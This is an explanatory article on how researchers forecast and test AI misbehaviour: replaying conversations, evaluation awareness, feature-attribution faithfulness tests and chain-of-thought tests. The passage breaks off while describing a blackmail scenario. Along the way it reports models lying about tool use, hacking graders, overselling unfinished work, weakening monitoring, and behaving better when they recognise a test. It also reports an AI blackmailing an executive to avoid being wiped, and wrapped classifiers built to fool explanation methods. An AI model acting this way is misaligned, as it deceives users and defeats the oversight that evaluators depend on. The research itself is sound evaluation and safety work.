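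Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts did no better than assuming unchanged rates. They scored better on 11 behaviours and worse on nine, and their average score was slightly worse. The score for a forecast rate $p$, when $K$ of $N$ real replies show the behaviour, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. This rule gives common behaviours more weight. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5 but lost more points than the 21-fold miss, because fabricated facts were nine times as common as calculator hacking. That loss almost exactly cancelled the gain from the accurate forecast for lying about tools.

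The forecasts came closer than the unchanged-rate assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. But a developer can't know in advance which behaviours belong in the first group, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the unchanged-rate assumption is off by at least that factor. A case such as lying about tools is more useful evidence, because the simulation gave warning of a threefold rise that the old rate could not have revealed.

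Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's predicted rates with rates derived from the challenging prompts. The simulation did better on six of nine kinds of disallowed content ($p = 0.047$). They do not treat this test as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the rates from the challenging prompts after seeing the results.

### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after release by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own users as well. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

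$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

The first part changes only the source of the conversations. The second keeps the model and its users the same and compares simulation with reality. If one part is 2 and the other is one half, their product is 1, so the forecast looks perfect even though each part is off by a factor of two.

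The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error in the calculator-hacking prediction. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating replies differed from the production version, and they have since changed the software.

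This is encouraging, since engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the comparison covers one launch, between two similar models with similar users, and it requires conversations that exist only after release. For the median behaviour, misbehaviour rates also varied more within one deployment than between successive deployments, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

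Agents, which carry out tasks by running software tools, are harder to simulate. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. An unreleased model acting on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model.

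A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge that compares single pairs could still miss a small difference in misbehaviour rates. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were just about within the margin of error of those in real use.

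### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model's reply depends on everything in its context, including signs that the conversation is a test. Let $B$ be a misbehaviour and $T$ the event that the model treats the conversation as a test. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(B)=\mathbb{P}(B\mid T)\,\mathbb{P}(T)+\mathbb{P}(B\mid \text{not }T)\,\big(1-\mathbb{P}(T)\big).$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it treats a conversation as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it treats every conversation in an evaluation as a test, the evaluation will give a rate of 1%. If it treats 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 9.55% of real conversations. Adding questions to the evaluation only makes the estimate of the 1% more precise.

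The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2, on real traffic, simulated traffic and six groups of traditional evaluations:

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in the rest |
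| The written reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real traffic mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The first row therefore shows that tests are easy to tell apart from real use, while the other rows better indicate how often GPT-5.2 took the difference into account unprompted. The simulation in this comparison had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, but a new model that reads another model's replies might find additional cues.

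Written reasoning can also understate the problem. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed an earlier OpenAI model, o3, through training. In one test of whether it would falsify logs, the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down. If its good behaviour depended on signs of monitoring, it could still misbehave in real use without them.

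Models that recognise a test can behave better or worse in it than they would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that adding one sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made safe decisions less often in tests than in comparable real situations.

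Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety.

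Developers therefore can't correct an evaluation by adding a fixed allowance for the model's awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that this awareness had shaped a choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

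A test can also give wrong results when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes recognition from a mismatch between the test and the setting it represents. The error in the calculator-hacking forecast seems to come from such a mismatch, since the simulated chats looked no more like tests than real ones did.

### Public conversations as a substitute

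Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This is the public collection on which Schwarzer and Niekum had tested worst-case forecasts. Its organisers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. It can therefore show roughly which failures are common, but it provides only weak evidence about small differences between two releases.

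The method fails on agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, a few very large errors probably account for most of that gap. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even the real rates came from ChatGPT, which people use for agentic work much less than they use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

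Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings agree because common faults, such as invented facts, dominate both scores. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary chats predict behaviour in dangerous situations. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured its own company's models.

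Real coding sessions would be a closer match for agents, but it matters whose sessions they are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce applied the same graders to two collections. In the public SWE-chat collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The mix of models may explain part of the difference, but a forecast based on replaying one collection could be badly wrong for the users in the other.

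### Rare failures, new abilities and attackers

Replaying conversations reveals only the failures that those conversations set off. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. To forecast beyond the sample, a tester must either make an assumption about the tail of the distribution, as Jones and colleagues do, or deliberately search for risky prefixes and correct for how they were chosen.

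The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They can extend that result only to kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears ten times. Applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

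New abilities change what people ask for. Few users would have given an older chatbot a task lasting several days, so its records contain few prefixes that would test a model built for such work. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a long-running model, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release evaluations had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

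The method is particularly ill-suited to attackers, because they adapt to the model they face. The stored prefixes contain attacks that people wrote against the old model, often after reading its replies. In the replay, nobody rewords a request when the new model refuses. After release, someone can publish a new jailbreak, and a prompt that appeared in no earlier conversation can arrive thousands of times in a day. The forecast of 15.9 unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies matched the real rate for the mix of people using ChatGPT in March 2026, but it gives no upper bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

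## Feature-removal tests of explanations

Replaying old conversations can show how often a model misbehaves, but not why it gave a particular answer. Feature attribution, a common way to explain a single output, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the entries on a loan application.

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a large network, so researchers check attributions indirectly. If the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes, then removing the highest-scored features should change the output a lot. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe the usual deletion test for images:

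1. Rank the pixels by score and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace the top group with something uninformative, run the model and record its output for the original class.
3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until none of the image is left.
4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell early, which counts in the explanation's favour.

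### What goes in place of a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it. In an image, the replacement may be black, random noise or a blurred copy of the same region. The supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) lists five options for text: hiding a word from the model's attention, cutting it out, replacing it with a mask token, setting its internal numbers to zero, or having a second language model fill the gap several times and averaging the results. Researchers who delete parts of a network's internals must also choose what to replace them with.

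A poor replacement can make a feature seem less or more important than it is. Replacing part of a black background with black pixels changes nothing, so the test may miss a region that matters. A patch of noise may change the output because the model wasn't trained on such images, and the tester can't easily separate that effect from the effect of losing information.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three attribution methods on MNIST handwritten digits. With uniform noise as the replacement, the gradient-based method Saliency had the best score (20.2) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the worst (25.2). With blur, LRP had the best score (19.3) and Saliency's worsened to 23.0. On a set of chest X-rays, they also varied the group size and whether to normalise the scores, and each of the three methods won under at least one of the 18 combinations. On ImageNet, Saliency had the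 best score under the standard settings and under the settings they picked to favour each method, but it came last when they averaged each method's rank over all 18 combinations.

They recommend averaging ranks in this way. This makes it harder for a researcher to pick a convenient setting, but the average still depends on which settings are included.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put the main choices into one formula. Let $S$ be the set of features that the tester keeps, $x_S$ their values, and $z$ the values that fill in the rest. The model's output with only $S$ present is

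$$f(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[f(x_S,z)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the perturbation distribution. Baseline replacement puts all of $q$'s probability on one fixed value, such as zero. Marginal replacement draws the missing values from the data regardless of the remaining features. Conditional replacement draws them from cases that match the remaining features.

### Two Shapley explanations of one model

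The choice of $q$ matters even for a model that a reader can fully understand. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a model, the method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each one causes. With $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big],$$

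where the sum runs over all sets $S$ that leave out feature $i$. SHAP, a widely used explanation method from 2017, estimates these values.

Take a model with two inputs that simply returns the first one, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and both have mean zero. To explain the output at the point $(1,1)$, the method needs four values:

| Features kept | Missing values drawn independently | Missing values drawn conditionally |
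|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the tester keeps $x_2$ alone. An independent draw for $x_1$ averages zero. A conditional draw always gives 1, because $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in every real case. With independent draws, the scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-1)\big]=0.$$

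With conditional draws, both features get the same score:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

### True to the model or true to the data

Those who want an explanation to be true to the model prefer the first answer, because the model never reads $x_2$ and changing $x_2$ alone would never change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that conditional Shapley values can give large scores to completely irrelevant features.

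Those who want an explanation to be true to the data object that independent draws create inputs that never occur, such as $(1,-1)$. A network's output on such inputs may be an accident of training. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that independent draws can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's postcode and $x_2$ is ethnicity. If a lender's model uses only the postcode, ethnicity would get a score of zero under independent draws, even though the model's decisions follow ethnicity exactly.

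A second model, $f'(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every real input. With independent draws, its scores are the reverse of those for $f$, zero for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$, so the scores show which input each model uses. With conditional draws, each feature scores one half for both models, because these draws reflect only what the models do on real data. The difference between the models would matter if the two inputs stopped matching after release.

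In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) reject independent draws as too sensitive to the model's behaviour outside the data, and conditional draws as too dependent on the distribution of the inputs. They propose ManifoldShap, which evaluates the model only in the region where real data lie. But no method with that restriction can distinguish $f$ from $f'$, since the two agree throughout the region. An auditor has to try some unrealistic inputs to find out which input a model uses, but not to find out whether its decisions correlate with ethnicity.

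### Models that look fair on artificial inputs

Anyone who knows how an explanation method builds its artificial inputs can design a model that makes the method produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, wrapped biased classifiers in code that kept their decisions on real data biased but made their explanations look innocuous. Their tests included extremely biased classifiers for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The attack works because the explanation methods mostly run the model on inputs unlike real ones, and the model can behave differently on those inputs.

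Lin and colleagues bound how much such a difference can matter. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input falls in the realistic region, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between two models there. If all outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, then

$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\le Q\,\Delta+2B(1-Q).$$

Suppose the two models agree on all realistic inputs, so $\Delta=0$, and take $B=1$. If 90% of filled-in inputs are realistic, the outputs with missing features can differ by at most 0.2. If only 10% are, they can differ by up to 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. With exact conditional draws, every filled-in input is realistic, so the difference must be zero. A wrapper that changes the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs therefore can't affect a conditional explanation. Lin and colleagues credit Frye and colleagues with showing that conditional removal can reveal the features that wrapped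 models hide.

The theorem assumes exact conditional draws, but a tester has to estimate the distribution, which Lin and colleagues warn is more complex and error-prone. If the estimate produces unrealistic inputs, a wrapper can again exploit them. A high conditional score for ethnicity is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses ethnicity, as the postcode example shows.

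Conditional draws can also make explanations less stable. When features are closely related, a small change in one can sharply change the likely values of the others. Lin and colleagues' guarantee against small input changes is therefore weaker for conditional replacement than for the other two kinds, unless the features are independent.

### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME, an explanation method from 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, usually a linear one. Hase and colleagues describe its default sampling for text, in which the software picks a number uniformly at random, removes that many words at random positions and records the model's output. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model to the samples, giving more influence to those more similar to the original, and uses the fitted weights as the words' scores.

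LIME draws the number of words to remove uniformly, so a sample is missing about half its words on average. The fit gives such samples less weight, but LIME's neighborhood still includes many texts that no user would write.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, or close variants of them, all fit a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

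$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of simple models, usually linear, $\xi$ is a random change drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ measures the error of the fit. The methods differ in the changes they make and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients, which measure how fast the output varies with each feature.

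| Method | Changes to the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random sets of features become zero, with LIME's weighting | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features become zero, with Shapley weighting | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single features, chosen at random | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
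| Integrated Gradients | The whole input, scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | The whole input, scaled by a factor that approaches 1 | Gradients |

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least

$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\max_{x}\ell(f,g,0,x),$$

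the worst error that even the best simple model must make somewhere. For example, the line $2x-1$ fits the curve $x^2$ closely near $x=1$, but at $x=0$ it gives −1 instead of 0. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood is one anybody cares about.

Their experiment is more informative on that point, because both of its neighbourhoods are in common use. They explained 100 predictions made by a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then changed the features that each method had rated least important. If an explanation is good, changing these features should have little effect on the output. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.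 Each group did best under the kind of change that its methods use to build explanations.

A deletion test can reject a correct explanation. Consider $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the point $(-1,2)$, where the output is −1. The gradient correctly gives $x_1$ a score of 3, since the output rises by 3 for each unit increase in $x_1$. But removing $x_1$ by setting it to zero increases it from −1 to 0, which raises the output to 2. Under the test, removing a feature with a high positive score is supposed to lower the output, so this result counts as an error.

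Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found this problem on credit records and images of skin lesions. For linear models, the gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers. They also prove that, for such models, methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, are optimal under the deletion test. Their revised test reverses the sign of a step when the replacement moves a feature in the opposite direction to its score. They recommend it for local explanations and keep the ordinary deletion test for methods that use a baseline.

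### When attributions do no better than guessing

People often use attributions to answer questions about small changes, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions with two common properties can fail to answer such questions any better than a coin flip.

The first property, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

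$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[f(X)\big].$$

The second property, linearity, applies when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to depend only on that feature's function and baseline values. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a user looks at a score and decides which of two behaviours the model has near $x$, such as rising or falling with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly recognises the two behaviours, taken over the worst model of each kind. The theorem states that

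$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing already achieves equality in the theorem's bound. The theorem requires that the baseline sometimes take values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the family of possible models be rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviours with various piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

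The proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness fixes the score at $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Someone can leave the model unchanged near $x$ and change it further away until that average produces any desired score. A model that rises near $x$ and one that falls near $x$ can therefore both score zero. Linearity extends the argument to more features.

A worst-case theorem does not rule out better behaviour in ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and tested 20 examples per network. They measured the true local behaviour by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much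 better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually ask about larger regions.

The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values when features depend on each other. In the two-input example, $f=x_1$ does not use $x_2$, yet $x_2$ receives a score of one half, which violates the theorem's linearity condition. This exclusion does not show that conditional values answer these questions better.

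Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To check whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, a tester can draw $n$ values uniformly from that range and look for a change in output larger than $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

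$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries detect an effect of one feature 92% of the time. Detecting an effect of ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. This test also uses a perturbation distribution, but the tester chooses it to match the question.

### Retraining after removal

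Other researchers kept the deletion test but tried to make the altered inputs familiar to the model. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced in 2019, the tester removes the highest-scored features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better on this test than choosing features at random.

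Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR measures the wrong thing, because an explanation concerns the information the original model used, while a retrained model can use anything left in the data. For example, a correct explanation of the two-input model identifies $x_1$ as the input the model relies on. If the tester removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model can use $x_2$ instead and lose no accuracy, so the explanation would fail ROAR.

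Another criticism of ROAR is the "sign issue". A feature can have a negative score for one class because it is stronger evidence for another, even though it carries information about both. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so these features stay in the data and the retrained model can learn from them.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top features, those an explanation rates as most important, instead of removing them. Their fastest version adjusts only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training data, and is about 100 times faster than keeping the top features and retraining the whole network. A second version removes features in order of the absolute value of their scores. They then measure the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the top features, averaged over different amounts of removal.

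On CIFAR-10, the gap was 20.0 points for Integrated Gradients, 5.2 for SmoothGrad and −1.4 for plain gradients. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 points with the ResNet50 network but only 3.3 with the SwinT network. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scored about 30 with both.

Cai and colleagues cite the success of Integrated Gradients on the smaller datasets as support for their tests, because theory led them to expect it. But they used the same baseline to compute Integrated Gradients and to replace removed features. Han and colleagues and Iselborn and colleagues both found that replacing features with a baseline favours methods of this type, so the agreement with theory is weak evidence that the tests are right.

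### Training on masked inputs

A developer can also train a model to handle missing features before anyone tests an explanation. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on both ordinary and masked inputs, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, removing the words that LIME rated most important lowered the original prediction by 52.4 points in an ordinary model and 45.8 in a mask-trained one. Removing the most damaging words, found by exhaustive search, lowered it by 56.3 and 49.3 points. Part of the larger drop in the ordinary model may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. The comparison can't prove this, because mask training may also change which words a model relies on.

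*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, they can't leak information from the explanation into the model, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method. During the test, *F-Fidelity* removes a random subset of the features that an explanation rates highly. It removes no more than the share masked during fine-tuning, so the test inputs resemble ones the model has already seen.

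"F-Fidelity: A Robust Framework for Faithfulness Evaluation of Explainable AI" checks its test by adding increasing amounts of noise to one explanation method's scores, which gives six versions. A good test should rank these from least to most noisy. When the test removes the highest-scored features, a rank correlation of −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 means the reverse order. With explanations from Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, on CIFAR-100, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 and ROAR scored +0.99, so ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards.

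The same partial removal without fine-tuning scored 0.20 in that comparison, so fine-tuning helped there. In the other three image comparisons with this type of network, partial removal ranked the explanations perfectly with or without fine-tuning. Limiting how much the test removes may therefore account for much of the improvement. The check also assumes that the original explanation was good enough for noise to make it worse.

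As with randomized smoothing, the result applies to the altered model, not the original. Deploying the mask-trained model avoids this problem but slightly reduces accuracy.

### Certificates for the stability of an explanation

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify a narrower property, the stability of an explanation. They treat an explanation as a set of important features, keep those and set the rest to zero. The explanation is stable if restoring a few more features rarely changes the prediction. In one of their examples, a network recognised a sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the label to coral reef.

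Let $\alpha$ be the mask that keeps the selected features, and let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be all the masks that keep them and add at most $r$ others. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\mathbb{P}_{\alpha'\sim\text{Uniform}(\Delta_r(\alpha))}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\text{ and }f(x\odot\alpha)\text{ give the same class}\big],$$

where $x\odot\alpha$ is the input with every unselected feature set to zero. The perturbation distribution is uniform over these masks, which is not the same as choosing the number of added features uniformly. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, so there are 147 ways to add one patch but 10,731 ways to add two. At $r=2$, about 98.6% of the draws therefore add exactly two patches.

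Estimating $\tau_r$ to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 samples, however large the model is. If none of the sampled additions changes the prediction, 59 samples are enough to show with the same confidence that at most 5% of additions do. Jin and colleagues call this second result a certificate of "hard stability", a term that originally meant that no addition changes the prediction. The sampled version is weaker. If one particular patch always changed the label, 59 samples at $r=2$ would miss it 45% of the time, because only 1.4% of the masks include it.

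An earlier method, MuS, does cover every possible addition of features, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs. When it keeps each feature with probability 0.25, it can certify at most two additions, and the heavy masking lowers accuracy. Sampling works on the original classifier and allows many more additions. In Jin and colleagues' tests on image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than random selections of features. The methods were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa, a language model.

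A stable explanation may not be faithful, because the stability rate compares masked inputs only with each other, not with the original image. If a network recognised a turtle in a full photograph but labelled every mostly blank image "coral reef", any small set of patches offered as an explanation of the turtle label would have a perfect stability rate for small $r$.

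## Edits and resampling in tests of written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers hope to use this text as a safety check, with a person or a second model reading it for deception or harmful plans before the answer takes effect. But if a model would give the same answer whatever it had written, harmless reasoning would offer little reassurance, and an alarming sentence might have no influence on what the model does.

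Researchers use "faithful" for two properties of a chain of thought. One is reliance, meaning the answer depends on the text. The other is disclosure, meaning the text reveals what influenced the answer. A chain of thought can have either without the other.

### Standard interventions

Four of the standard tests edit the chain and measure reliance. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, adapt them from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. A fifth test plants a hint in the prompt and measures disclosure, as in the work of Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The versions in these two papers work as follows:

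| Intervention | What the tester does | Source of the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keeps the first third of the chain | None |
| Filler | Replaces every character with a dot | One fixed symbol |
| Added mistake | Replaces one word with its antonym | A second model |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the first three quarters of the chain | A second model, after which the tested model finishes the chain |
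| Planted hint | Adds a cue to the question that favours a wrong answer | Five types of hint |

Truncation and filler put all the probability on one altered text per chain. For mistakes and paraphrases, the perturbation distribution depends on which second model writes them and on its instructions. *RFEval* (2026), for example, prompts a model to write flawed reasoning by choosing one or two errors from a fixed list.

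The tester must also decide what happens to the steps after an edit. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Mistral-7B trained only for accuracy. On school maths problems, they replaced single steps with irrelevant facts and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. The average drop was 1.16 when the model rewrote the later steps and 1.10 when those steps stayed in place, both equivalent to making the answer about three times less likely. When they deleted the step and everything after it, the drop was 3.95, equivalent to making the answer about 50 times less likely.

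### Why an answer changes or stays the same

An edit to a model's written reasoning can change the answer without showing that the model relied on what the reasoning said. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that the share of answers that change after an edit substantially overstates this reliance, because disrupting the format of the reasoning changes behaviour by itself. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler isolated the effect of the content, which was modest but statistically reliable.

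An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to chains of thought from nine open models, using problems that all nine had solved. Each model then continued its own edited chain eight times. The models usually recovered, even from invented facts and wrong steps, often by expressing doubt (for example, "wait") and checking their work. Some edits more than tripled the length of the chain. A model can therefore keep its answer because it corrects the damage in writing, in which case it still relies on written reasoning.

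Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy in the same experiments, although it was meant to preserve the content. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt. Lanham and colleagues had intended paraphrasing to test whether a model hides information in its exact wording, but removing a word like "wait" could change the answer even if the model hid nothing.

Some models also notice when someone has altered their reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting reasoning that opposed the model's preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the tampering with 67.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and resisted it in 48.6% of cases. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning chains. If a model dismisses an inserted sentence as foreign, the test reveals little about the influence of sentences the model writes itself.

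### The blackmail reanalysis

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use resampling to avoid inserting text the model did not write. They cut off a chain of thought at a chosen sentence and have the same model write the rest again, much as deployment simulation regenerates a reply to a stored conversation.

They applied this to a scenario from earlier research on misbehaving agents. An AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. For each sentence $S_i$ in a trace, they measured its importance:

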